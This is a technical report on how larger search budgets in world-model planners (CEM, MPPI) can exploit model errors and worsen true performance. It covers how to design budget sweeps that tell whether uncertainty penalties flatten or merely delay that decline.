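# Uncertainty penalties, ensembles and pessimism against planner overoptimization

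## How more search can produce worse plans

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions. An agent, such as a robot arm, can use one to test actions before taking them. Its planner is the search procedure that proposes many action sequences, uses the model to predict where each would lead, computes a cost for each predicted outcome, and selects the sequence with the lowest cost for the agent to carry out. The planner's search budget for each decision consists of the number of candidate sequences per round, the number of rounds of refinement, and the horizon, which is the number of steps in each sequence.

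A larger search budget often produces better plans. However, the planner compares plans using only the predicted cost, which comes from the model, while the user cares about the true cost, which is incurred when the agent executes the plan. Beyond some budget, the predicted cost can keep falling while the true cost rises again. That turning point is the onset of overoptimization, and a plot of true performance against search budget is an overoptimization curve. Countermeasures exist, such as penalising plans on which several models disagree, but they are hard to judge without first knowing how the planner performs without them.

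### Learned models, learned costs and offline data

Most of the experiments below use world models that work on images. An encoder turns a camera image into a long list of numbers, the latent state. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The user specifies the goal as an image, which the same encoder converts to a latent state. The planner then searches for actions that minimize the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal's latent state. Some released models add a small term for the robot's own position. With this setup, users can specify a new task with a goal image instead of writing a reward function.

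Three released models come up repeatedly in this report. DINO-WM puts a learned predictor on top of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. JEPA-WM uses the same encoder with a different predictor. LeWorldModel, or LeWM, is a compact model whose developers trained the encoder and predictor together from pixels. The developers of all three trained them offline on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, then froze the weights. But the planner can propose action sequences unlike any in those recordings, and no new observation corrects the model's predictions about them during the search.

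### One round of the cross-entropy method

The usual planner for these models is the cross-entropy method (CEM). *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) uses the CEM settings from the released DINO-WM and LeWM planners. Each plan has 25 actions, in five blocks of five.

1. **Sample.** The planner draws 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution over sequences. In the first round this distribution is broad: Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, start it at mean zero and unit variance.
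2. **Predict.** The world model rolls each of the 300 sequences forward, and the planner computes the predicted cost of each.
3. **Keep the cheapest.** The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost, called the elites, and throws away the other 270.
4. **Refit.** The planner moves the Gaussian onto the elites. Its new mean is the average of the elites, μ = (1/K) Σ a, and its new covariance is their scatter around that average, (1/K) Σ (a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ, where K is the number of elites.

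The next round samples from the refitted Gaussian. After 30 rounds, the planner has scored 9,000 sequences and returns the mean of the last Gaussian as its plan. That mean is an average of plans that scored well, but the planner never scores the mean itself, as Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*

This loop never tests its samples in the real environment. Each round concentrates samples around those that had a low predicted cost in the previous round, so if the model wrongly assigns a low cost to some region of action space, later rounds sample that region more.

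Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) differs from CEM at steps 3 and 4. As *When to Refine* (2026) briefly notes, CEM refits to the lowest-cost candidates and ignores the rest, while MPPI weights every sampled perturbation of the plan by its trajectory cost. In the standard form, the weight falls exponentially with cost, so high-cost samples still have a small influence, and a temperature setting controls how strongly low-cost samples are favoured. Other planners skip sampling and follow the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the actions, but all of these methods still optimise the cost predicted by the model.

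In practice, agents usually replan by executing only the start of a plan, observing where they ended up, and planning again. This gives them a chance to recover from a bad plan, so a success rate measured with replanning can hide how often a single search went wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a model's cost predictions are right on average for every plan, the plan with the lowest predicted cost will tend to cost more than predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysts who rank options by estimated value and pick the top one. These analysts should expect disappointment on average even when every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose value has been overestimated.

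Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves this for values, and the same proof works for costs with the signs reversed. Let P be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and T the plan with the lowest true cost. P's predicted cost is no higher than T's, and its true cost is no lower, so P's shortfall (its true cost minus its predicted cost) is at least as large as T's. The prediction errors don't affect which plan is T, so T's expected shortfall is zero, and P's is therefore zero or more.

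The effect grows with the number of options. If all plans are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of three plans is on average 0.85 standard deviations worse than it looked. Smith and Winkler's figure for ten options, which Ben-Haim reproduces, is 1.54. Russell and Norvig's textbook, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011), gives about 2 for thirty.

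*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to world-model planners. If the candidates differ little in true value and the scoring errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N), where N is the number of candidates. This overestimate grows slowly with more search. The factor multiplying σ is 3.4 for 300 candidates and 4.3 for 9,000. The formula is a large-N approximation and is too high for small N. For ten candidates it gives a factor of 2.1, while the exact figure is 1.54.

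The curse is milder when the plans differ a lot in true cost, because the best one usually still gets chosen. It is also milder when the errors are positively correlated across plans, because they partly cancel in the comparison. For example, a model that underestimates every plan's cost by the same amount still ranks the plans perfectly. This is why σ in Jia and colleagues' formula measures only the part of the error that varies between candidates.

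The curse implies a gap between predicted and true cost, but it does not by itself imply that more search makes the executed plan worse. If the errors are bell-shaped, have the same spread for every plan and are unrelated to true cost, then a plan with a lower predicted cost also has a slightly lower true cost on average. Drawing more such candidates widens the gap without making the chosen plan worse. More search raises the true cost only if the errors break these assumptions, for instance by being rare and huge, or much larger in some regions than in others.

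Offline training tends to produce uneven errors of this kind. According to Jia and colleagues, a world model predicts well near its training data and worse away from it. CEM shifts its samples every round instead of choosing from a fixed list, so it can move from a region where the model is accurate to one where the model is badly wrong, and the low predicted costs there will keep it in place.

The same selection applies to safety limits. Constrained CEM, a common way to plan under a limit, allows a plan to join the elites only if its predicted safety cost is below the limit. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, a 2025 paper on planning with learned safety costs, notes that this method treats the cost estimates as exact. When they are not, dangerous plans can pass the filter because the model underestimates their safety cost, and a longer search is more likely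 to find one. The relevant measure is the violation rate, the share of episodes in which the agent breaks a limit, but the curves that follow measure success at reaching a goal.

### The unprotected curve

Tian and colleagues measured the curve directly. They ran CEM once on each problem, took the plan it would have returned after every iteration, and executed each of those plans in the simulator from the same starting state, without replanning. They tested DINO-WM on 148 problems in Wall, where an agent has to get through a door into the next room. They tested LeWM on 200 problems each in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom, another navigation task.

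On Wall, the success rate peaks at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then falls to 0.39 after 30, the released setting, and 0.28 after 60. Past the peak, the predicted cost keeps falling while the true cost rises. In a typical failure, the model predicts that the agent reaches the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall. This is an exploiting plan, which is a plan that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

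Cube and TwoRoom have the same shape with much less at stake. Success on Cube goes from 0.68 at its best iteration to 0.64 after 30, and on TwoRoom from 0.80 to 0.77. Over the 30 iterations the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 across the three tasks, so the planner's own objective gives no hint that anything is wrong. (Wall is an extreme case for a known reason, mislabelled positions in its training data.)

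The effect of a larger search budget also seems to depend on whether it goes to more candidates or more rounds. Tian and colleagues tripled the candidates per round to 900 and kept 30 rounds, for a total of 27,000 scored plans. Success on Wall was 0.45, if anything slightly above the 0.39 of the standard budget. Doubling the rounds to 60 took only 18,000 scored plans, but success was 0.28. This fits the idea that repeated refitting does more damage on Wall than the number of candidates does. The order reversed on Cube, where more candidates gave 0.59 and more rounds gave 0.64, and the two barely differed on TwoRoom (0.76 and 0.75). A result for one way of increasing search therefore need not carry over to another.

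On Wall, Tian and colleagues also executed 50 of the candidates from a given iteration and measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. The average share was 85% at iteration 10, just before the peak, but only 44% at iteration 20. By then, most of the predicted difference between the candidates CEM keeps and those it discards is model error. The average is still positive, so a candidate with a lower predicted cost usually still has a somewhat lower true cost. The losses presumably come from problems where the share is well below 44%.

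Zhang and Li found a related decay on PointMaze (steering a ball through a maze) and Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block to a target pose). They executed 64 candidates from the first round of a short CEM search and 64 from the last, then scored the model's top pick on a scale where 0 means it always picks the best candidate and 1 means it does no better than chance. The scores were 0.3 to 0.4 in the first round and about 0.6 in the last. The search selects candidates by the model's cost, so later candidates differ mainly in ways that the cost cannot distinguish.

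*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replicated the Wall curve, running DINO-WM on Wall with five random seeds and 50 starts per seed. Success peaked at 57.6%, again at iteration 11, and fell to 35.6% at iteration 30. This is good evidence that the result is real, but weaker evidence that the effect is widespread, because the model and task were the same.

### How often a planner loses what it had

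To compare planners, Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate. Take all the problems that the plan of at least one iteration solves. The adversarial rate is the fraction of those that the final plan fails. On Wall with CEM, some iteration solved 122 of the 148 problems and the final plan failed 64 of these, which gives 52%. They computed it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner:

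| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
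| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The results range from 0% to 68%, and neither the model nor the planner alone determines the result. DINO-WM with CEM, for example, gets 52% in one case and 0% in two others. MPPI does worse than CEM on Wall with both models, and about the same on Cube and TwoRoom.

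The adversarial rate differs from the drop in the success curve, and it would be positive even if plans only alternated between success and failure with no downward trend. On Wall, 82% of problems are solved at some iteration, but no single iteration solves more than 56%, because different problems are solved at different times and some later fail again. The predicted costs are evidence against alternation alone. On every problem where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), the planner moved from a successful plan to a failing one because the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

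Replanning hides much of this problem. With replanning, CEM's success on Wall rises from 0.39 to 0.88, though part of that gain comes from a benchmark protocol that stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the problem begins. Success also rises from 0.64 to 0.70 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.85 on TwoRoom.

### Where more search helps or does nothing

More search often does harm, but in many measured cases success just levels off. Zhang and colleagues ran LeWM at a range of fixed depths up to 30 iterations, with replanning. On PushT, TwoRoom and Reacher (a two-joint arm), success was highest at 30 iterations, at 88.4%, 90.0% and 72.0%, and stopping somewhat earlier changed little. Only Cube peaked early, at 67.3% with 10 iterations. In a separate three-seed comparison, Cube fell from 71.3% at 10 iterations to 61.0% at 30. The Reacher result is surprising given the 47% adversarial rate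 in the table. Either replanning repairs most of the lost plans there, or much of that 47% is flicker.

The same paper also tested TD-MPC2, a planner that scores actions with learned values, on 19 simulated control tasks. Stopping after 3.8 rounds on average kept 98.9% of the return of the best fixed depth, and 96.1% on the worst task. The curves are flat, but the deepest fixed setting was 12 rounds, so they don't show what happens at 30 or 60.

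A larger search budget sometimes helps a great deal. Zhang and Li compared a small search (5 rounds of 64 samples) with the released one (30 rounds of 300), executing a single plan with no replanning. With JEPA-WM, success rose from 12.5% to 67.4% on Push-T, and even on Wall it rose from 27.1% to 73.6%. These gains are consistent with the declining curves, because success could have peaked between the two budgets and then fallen to a level still far above where it started.

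When gradient planners search longer, their plans seem to stop improving rather than get much worse. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tracked one such planner on AntMaze, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Over 720 planning states, the true error of the executed plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after all 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout the run, and the gap between predicted and true error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

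*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) reports a smaller test that isolates a single decision. Starting from identical histories on PushT, a learned planner got 4, 8 or 12 updates at one planning step and 8 at every later step. It succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. In both cases lost with more updates, the extra updates produced a plan with a much lower predicted cost (10.3 against 19.7 in one, 7.5 against 21.7 in the other). Both cases come from the same scene, so they show that this failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

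Jia and colleagues offer the most useful test so far of whether more search will help. They take a task with a known solution and compute the planner's predicted cost for that solution. If it is lower than the predicted cost of every plan the planner tried, the planner failed because it never sampled the right plan, which they call a search failure. If some failing plan has an equal or lower predicted cost, the model ranks the options wrongly, which is a scoring failure. On PushT with DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures were search failures. On short tasks from Metaworld, a robot-arm benchmark, all 67 were scoring failures. The Metaworld cost function separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) when applied to images of what really happened, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions.

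With a search four times larger, success on PushT rose from 62 to 70 of 96 tasks with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld with DINO-WM, success fell from 45 to 43 of 112 tasks, even though the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of them. With JEPA-WM, success on Metaworld instead rose from 27 to 34, though this change could be chance (p = 0.21).

The type of failure can change with the distance to the goal and the precision of the model's weights. When Jia and colleagues placed the PushT goal twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures became scoring failures. They also compressed the predictor by storing its weights at lower precision, without changing the task or planner. The share of DINO-WM's failures on their development tasks that were scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits. JEPA-WM tolerated more compression, with a share of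 38% at 5 bits and 73% at 4 bits. A search budget that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for a compressed copy of it.

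## Designing a budget sweep that tells a flatter curve from a delayed one

Most countermeasures to overoptimization change the quantity the planner minimises. A typical one adds an uncertainty penalty, so the planner ranks each plan *a* by ĉ(a) + λu(a). Here ĉ is the predicted cost, u is the uncertainty of that prediction (for example, how much several models disagree about it), and λ is the penalty weight.

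An uncertainty penalty that improves results at the planner's usual search budget may have flattened the overoptimization curve, so that plans deteriorate more slowly, or not at all, as the search grows. Or it may only have delayed the deterioration, so that the same decline appears at a larger budget. A developer who later gets faster hardware and searches ten times harder would then run into that decline. To tell which has happened, the developer needs a budget sweep, which means running the planner at many budgets, with and without the penalty, and comparing the curves.

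### Choose the budget axis

A sweep should vary one part of the search budget at a time. On Wall, tripling the candidates per round did no visible damage but doubling the rounds did, so a sweep that changed both at once would be hard to interpret.

The number of rounds is the part of the budget that takes the least compute to vary, because one long CEM run contains all the shorter ones. Tian and colleagues got their curves this way. Once the agent replans, however, each budget needs its own run, because each plan changes the situation the agent faces when it makes the next one. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) is a good template for such runs. It compares 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 rounds and reuses the same random seed and initial proposals at each budget, so a lucky first sample can't explain a difference between budgets.

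The number of candidates is harder to isolate because, in CEM, a larger population also changes where later rounds sample. Jia and colleagues avoided this by executing a fixed set of 30 recorded action sequences on each of 168 Metaworld tasks, then using the model to choose from random subsets of different sizes. With DINO-WM, the chosen sequence succeeded on 45% of tasks when the subset held one candidate, 54% when it held five, and 50% when it held all thirty. Over the same range, the share of tasks where at least one candidate in the subset succeeded rose from 45% to 95%.

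When the tasks were split by how well the model ranked the thirty candidates, going from one candidate to thirty raised success from 47% to 63% in the third where the ranking was best and lowered it from 42% to 32% in the third where it was worst. An average curve can therefore look almost flat while more search lowers success on some of the tasks, so it's worth plotting groups of tasks separately.

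The budgets should also extend well past the point where performance starts to decline. In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, a planner that aims at a learned target on PushT goes from 3.9% success after one round to 52.3% after thirty, improving at every step. That curve has no decline to flatten or delay, so testing a penalty on it could only show whether the penalty hurts performance.

### Fix the model and the scoring

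The sweep should vary only the budget and the penalty weight. The model's weights and numerical precision, the cost function, the horizon and the data should all stay fixed. Compressing a predictor was enough to turn search failures into scoring failures, so changing the model between budgets would spoil the comparison.

Uncertainty penalties usually need several predictions per plan, and averaging several predictions can improve planning by itself. The baseline should therefore use the same set of predictions with the penalty weight λ set to zero. Zhang and colleagues did this in their test of disagreement penalties, where the planner made four randomised predictions for every candidate at every weight, including zero.

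Results from one frozen model are also weak evidence about a method in general. Zhang and colleagues trained world models for TwoRoom on data that left out one region, then sent the agent to goals inside that region. A disagreement penalty raised success by 20 points with one model and lowered it by 4 with another trained on a second sample of data. Supporting a claim about a type of penalty therefore requires repeating the whole sweep on several independently trained models.

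### Test with and without replanning

A test without replanning shows what one search produced, while a test with replanning shows how the deployed agent will do, and the results can differ a lot. Tian and colleagues tested a penalty on plans whose actions don't match the model's own predicted motion. On Wall, it raised success from 0.39 to 0.76 without replanning, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 with replanning.

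Part of that difference comes from the budgets, which were 10 rounds per search with replanning and 30 without. A sweep should use the same budgets in both modes. With replanning, it should also keep the number of actions between plans fixed and record how many times the agent planned. A cautious planner that takes longer to reach the goal runs more searches, each of which is another chance to pick a bad plan.

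### Record predicted cost, true cost and violations

A bad result at a large budget could mean that errors in the model led the search to a bad plan, or that the search never found a good one. Comparing the predicted cost with the true cost helps to tell these apart. When Jia and colleagues made the search on Metaworld four times larger, the predicted cost fell on almost every task, but the true cost fell on only 48 of 112 with DINO-WM and 53 with JEPA-WM. For a penalised planner, the log should record the predicted cost and the penalty separately, since their sum can fall when either one does.

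A budget sweep needs to measure safety separately from return, because a larger search can raise the violation rate while barely changing return. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports return and violation rate for planners with 512 sequences per round and with 128 times as many. On PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task, the larger search barely changed CEM's return (0.98 to 0.94) but raised its violation rate from 0.18 to 0.26. MPPI's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, and its violation rate hardly changed (0.23 to 0.24).

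Mean safety cost is a poor substitute for the violation rate. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares learned agents, but the same arithmetic applies to planners. On Ant, a simulated walking task, one agent broke its cost limit in 18.4% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and another broke it in 35.6%, by about 6. The average excess across all episodes was therefore about 2.2 for both. A sweep should record both how often the agent breaks the limit and by how much, since more search could affect either.

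### Cross penalty weights with budgets

The core of the sweep is a grid that runs several penalty weights, including zero, at every budget. Zhang and colleagues tested seven nonzero weights, four of them penalties, with 100 random seeds per weight, but every run in that test used 30 rounds. On Cube, all four penalties improved success, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. Their other runs show that success on Cube without a penalty had already fallen from its peak by 30 rounds, so the gain could mean a slower decline or a later one, and adding seeds at the same budget would not show which.

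*Successive Convexification* tests each safety margin at two budgets, which is better than using only one. Two budgets can show that violations rise, but not where the rise begins or whether it later levels off. A more sensible minimum is five or six budgets spread over at least a hundredfold range.

The effect of a penalty weight can also change during a search. As CEM or MPPI converges, the candidates become more alike and their predicted values move closer together. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of candidate values shrank roughly 70-fold over six rounds of TD-MPC2. If uncertainty shrinks by a smaller factor, a fixed λ makes the penalty matter more in later rounds. Tian and colleagues instead rescale their penalty every round to match the spread in predicted cost. Both choices are reasonable, but they can produce differently shaped curves, so a sweep's report should state which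 one it used.

### Match the compute

An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute to run as one model. Zhang and colleagues count the work in one search as S × K × H × n, where S is the number of candidates per round, K is the number of predictions per candidate, H is the horizon and n is the number of rounds. With K = 5, 30 rounds take as many model evaluations as 150 rounds with K = 1.

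The sweep should produce two plots. Plotting results against the number of plans scored shows how the penalty responds to stronger selection, and so whether it flattens the curve or delays it. Plotting them against model evaluations, or running time, shows whether the penalty justifies the computation it uses. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* that using extra computation to make more predictions per plan reduces random noise in its score but leaves any bias in place, while using it to score more plans makes an overoptimistic choice more likely.

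### Pair the episodes and give intervals

Every cell of the grid should use the same starts and goals. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares budgets this way, counting the episodes where a reduced budget succeeds and the full budget fails (rescues) and those where the reverse happens (breaks).

In one test on Cube, a planner succeeded in 83 of 100 episodes when it scored 300 sequences and in 85 when it scored 9,000. The smaller search succeeded in 10 episodes where the larger one failed, but failed in 12 where the larger one succeeded. Under the statistical model used, the probability that the smaller budget was really no more than two points worse was only 0.503. With 600 sequences, the planner succeeded in 92 episodes, gaining 13 and losing 6 relative to the 9,000-sequence search, and the same probability was 0.981.

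We can use the same counts to estimate how many episodes a sweep needs. If a fraction d of episodes change outcome between two settings, the standard error of the difference in success rate over n episodes is about √(d/n). With d = 0.22, as in the 300-sequence test, 100 episodes give a 95% interval of about ±9 points. Narrowing that to ±3 points takes roughly 940 episodes. Many published differences between penalties are too small to detect reliably with the number of episodes used.

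The number of episodes should be fixed in advance. Li and colleagues check their results as episodes accumulate and stop once the probability passes 0.95. In one Push-T run, a budget passed after 20 episodes with a probability of 0.956, but the probability was only 0.510 over the full 100 episodes.

Planner results also vary between runs on identical episodes. Liu and colleagues ran the same planner with the same model three times on the same 50 AntMaze tasks. It solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them, and 48% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. Each cell therefore needs several planner seeds. Confidence intervals should come from resampling tasks, with all of each task's seeds kept together, because ten seeds on 50 tasks don't give 500 independent episodes.

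A claim that the curve has levelled off needs a further test, because failing to detect a rise is weak evidence that there isn't one. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) uses equivalence tests (two one-sided tests, or TOST) to argue that different world models plan equally well under four planners. These tests support a claim of "no difference" only if the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. For a budget sweep, one could decide beforehand that a rise of less than three points per tenfold increase in search counts as flat, then check whether the confidence interval excludes larger rises.

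### Four effects on a log-budget axis

Let h be the failure or violation rate without the penalty, and let x be the base-10 logarithm of the search budget, so each unit of x is a tenfold increase in search. A penalty can change the curve of h against x in four basic ways, or in a combination of them.

| Effect | Curve with the penalty | What it looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower level | h(x) − c | The rise starts at the same budget and is just as steep, but the rate is c lower throughout |
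| Delay | h(x − d) | The same curve, moved to the right; each failure rate now occurs at 10^d times the budget |
| Smaller slope | the same starting level plus a fraction of the rise in h | The rise starts at the same budget, but each tenfold increase in search adds less harm |
| Plateau | rises, then levels off below h | Beyond some budget, more search adds no more harm |

A flatter curve may have a smaller slope or a plateau. A log budget axis makes a delay easy to see, because a delay by any constant factor shifts the curve sideways by a constant distance.

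Some of these shapes are easy to confuse because, on a straight stretch of the curve, moving it down and moving it right give the same line. The results Tian and colleagues report for their check are an example. From 30 to 60 rounds on Wall, success fell from 0.39 to 0.28 without the check and from 0.76 to 0.65 with it, a loss of 0.11 both times. The check raised success by 0.37 at each budget and left the slope between them unchanged, which fits either a lower failure level or a delay. Telling these apart requires budgets on both sides of each onset, where the curve bends.

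A delay is also easy to mistake for a smaller slope, because over the same range of budgets the delayed curve is still in its shallow early part while the unprotected one is already climbing. Comparing slopes at the same failure rate avoids this mistake. If both curves are equally steep at a 20% failure rate, for example, the penalty has delayed the harm but not slowed it. The sweep therefore has to continue until the penalised planner deteriorates too, or until the budget exceeds any that the developer plans to use.

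Failure rates can't exceed 100%, so every curve eventually levels off. A plateau is evidence of flattening only if it is below the level the unprotected planner reaches.

### One budget, and the planner's best budget

At a single budget, all four effects appear as a lower failure rate with the penalty. A fall from 40% to 20% could come from any of them, but they imply very different results at ten times the budget. Trying more penalty weights at the original budget doesn't help, because each weight gives only one point on a curve of unknown shape.

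Testing at a single large budget also makes the penalty look more useful than it is. The unprotected planner may be well past its peak at that budget, and its user could search less instead (a stopping rule can try to pick when to stop automatically). On Wall, Zhang and colleagues found that scoring each candidate with five randomised predictions instead of one raised success after 30 rounds from 0.356 to 0.508. But the planner with one prediction reached 0.576 after 11 rounds, with about a fourteenth of the computation.

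A penalized planner at its best budget therefore has to beat the unprotected planner at its own best budget. A penalty that only delays the decline can pass this test if larger searches keep finding better plans, because the planner collects more of those gains before the decline and reaches a higher peak. If larger searches had stopped finding better plans before the decline began, the peak is no higher and the penalty has only widened the range of acceptable budgets. That still has some value when the best budget varies between tasks and nobody knows it in advance.

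The best budget has to be chosen on different episodes from those used for the final score. Otherwise the reported score tends to be too high, because picking the highest of many noisy results favours lucky ones, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. For CEM on TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues report 0.80 at the round that did best on the test problems and 0.77 at the round chosen on separate problems. The penalty weight also has to be chosen on separate episodes, since picking the best of five weights on the test episodes would tend to inflate the penalised planner's score.

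### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how a very good penalty can fail to flatten anything. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploiting plan, and that its predicted cost is so low that the planner always chooses it if the search samples it. With N independent candidates, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N, where p = 0.001.

With p at 0.001, the failure rate is 9.5% for 100 candidates and 63% for 1,000. A penalty that stops 90% of exploiting plans from ever winning lowers p to 0.0001, because the remaining 10% still have low predicted cost and low estimated uncertainty. The failure rate is then 9.5% at 1,000 candidates and 63% at 10,000, the same figures at ten times the budget. In general, a penalty that misses a share m of exploiting plans shifts the curve to the right by a factor of 1/m. Catching 99% of them would therefore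 delay the curve by a factor of 100 without flattening it.

Someone who tested only N = 1,000 would see failures drop from 63% to 9.5% and might reasonably conclude that the penalty had mostly solved the problem.

The result depends on how the misses are distributed across problems. Suppose instead that the penalty catches every exploiting plan in 90% of problems and none in the other 10%, perhaps because those problems involve an object that all the models in the ensemble get wrong. The penalty still catches 90% of exploiting plans overall.

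| Candidates | No penalty | Misses 10% of exploiting plans in every problem | Misses all exploiting plans in 10% of problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The two penalties are indistinguishable with 100 candidates, but with 100,000, one has failed completely and the other has plateaued at 10%. The detection rate on a fixed set of bad plans is 90% for both, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

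### Adaptive search

The calculation assumes that draws are independent and that the miss rate stays fixed. CEM violates both assumptions, usually for the worse. It resamples near the plans that scored best, so exploitative plans that the penalty misses can become more common as the search goes on.

To get a feel for the size of this effect, suppose the planner samples 300 candidates per round and the share of undetected exploiting plans starts at 1 in 10,000. If the share never changes, the failure rate reaches about 59% after 30 rounds. If it doubles every round, five rounds are enough to reach 60%. The penalty also buys much less time. Cutting the initial share tenfold used to postpone the harm by a factor of ten. With doubling, it postpones the harm by a little over three rounds, because three to four doublings make up a factor of ten. (The opposite can also happen. If early rounds settle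 on good plans far from any exploiting region, the share falls and the curve levels off.)

The miss rate can also rise because the search favours plans whose errors go undetected. The planner minimises predicted cost and penalty together, so the plans that remain after many rounds tend to be those whose errors cause little ensemble disagreement. A detection rate measured on random plans is a poor guide to the rate on these plans.

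Liu and colleagues measured something similar for predicted cost alone. At 300 states in AntMaze, they executed eight recorded action sequences and eight that the planner had produced by gradient search on the same frozen model. The rank correlation between predicted and true error was 0.41 for the recorded sequences and −0.03 for the planner's, so the model could not usefully rank its own planner's output. On average, the model underestimated the error by 1.9 for the recorded sequences and by 17.4 for the planner's.

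Jia and colleagues found a similar gradient on Metaworld, where the model went from overestimating the true cost to underestimating it as the search got more freedom to choose. The model overestimated the cost by 0.23 for a typical nearest recorded sequence, and by 0.14 when it chose the lowest-cost of 100 recorded sequences. For the lowest-cost of CEM's final candidates, it underestimated the cost by 0.29.

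### An error bound for every reachable plan

A penalty flattens the curve only if, for every plan the search can reach, it is at least as large as the amount by which the model underestimates that plan's cost. If it is large enough for most plans but not all, it only delays the curve, because a longer search can still find plans that exploit the model's errors.

*WOMBET* (2026), a method for transferring experience between tasks, explicitly assumes that the ensemble's uncertainty is at least as large as the distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions. Under this assumption, a planner that subtracts a suitable uncertainty penalty from predicted return maximises a lower bound on the true return, so a larger search can only raise the guaranteed return. The assumption is difficult to satisfy because it must hold for every state and every action.

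With errors of a familiar kind, covering many plans at once is surprisingly cheap. Suppose each plan *a* has a known error scale σ(a), and that the chance of the model underestimating its cost by more than t·σ(a) is at most exp(−t²/2), as it is for a normal distribution with that standard deviation. For N plans, the chance that any of them exceeds its limit is at most N·exp(−t²/2). Setting this equal to a tolerated probability δ gives

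t = √(2 ln(N/δ)).

For δ = 0.05, the multiplier t is 3.9 for 100 plans, 4.5 for 1,000 and 4.9 for 10,000. Searching a hundred times as many plans therefore requires a penalty only about a quarter larger. The argument requires the set of plans to be fixed without looking at the errors, but the errors don't have to be independent.

The planner then ranks plans by their penalised cost, ĉ(a) + t·σ(a). With 95% probability, no plan's true cost exceeds its penalised cost. The chosen plan has the lowest penalised cost, so its true cost is then no higher than the penalised cost of any other candidate. Suppose the candidates always include a familiar plan with a predicted cost of 10 and an error scale of 0.2. Whatever the other candidates are, the chosen plan's true cost is then at most 10.8 with 100 candidates and at most 11.0 with 10,000, which is very close to a flat curve.

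Jia and colleagues prove a related bound for a planner with no penalty. If all N candidates share one error scale σ, the chosen plan's true cost exceeds that of the best candidate by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average. The planner picks another plan over the best candidate only because of prediction errors, so the loss can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest error in the set. That gap grows slowly with N, as does the bound, which suggests that the number of candidates is not the main problem. When every plan has the same σ, a penalty proportional to σ adds the same amount to each cost and doesn't change which plan is chosen. Penalties are useful because σ differs between plans, and they work only if they reflect those differences accurately.

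CEM chooses its plans by looking at predicted costs, which violates the condition that the set of plans be fixed. Jia and colleagues state that none of their conditions holds for CEM as run. One solution is to cover every plan the planner could propose. A plan of 25 two-dimensional actions has 50 numbers, and allowing each number 100 values gives 10^100 possible plans. The multiplier that covers them all is 21.6. This makes the penalty more than four times as large as for 10,000 fixed plans, so the planner would be very cautious. But the guarantee then holds for any search on that grid, regardless of its budget or how it adapts.

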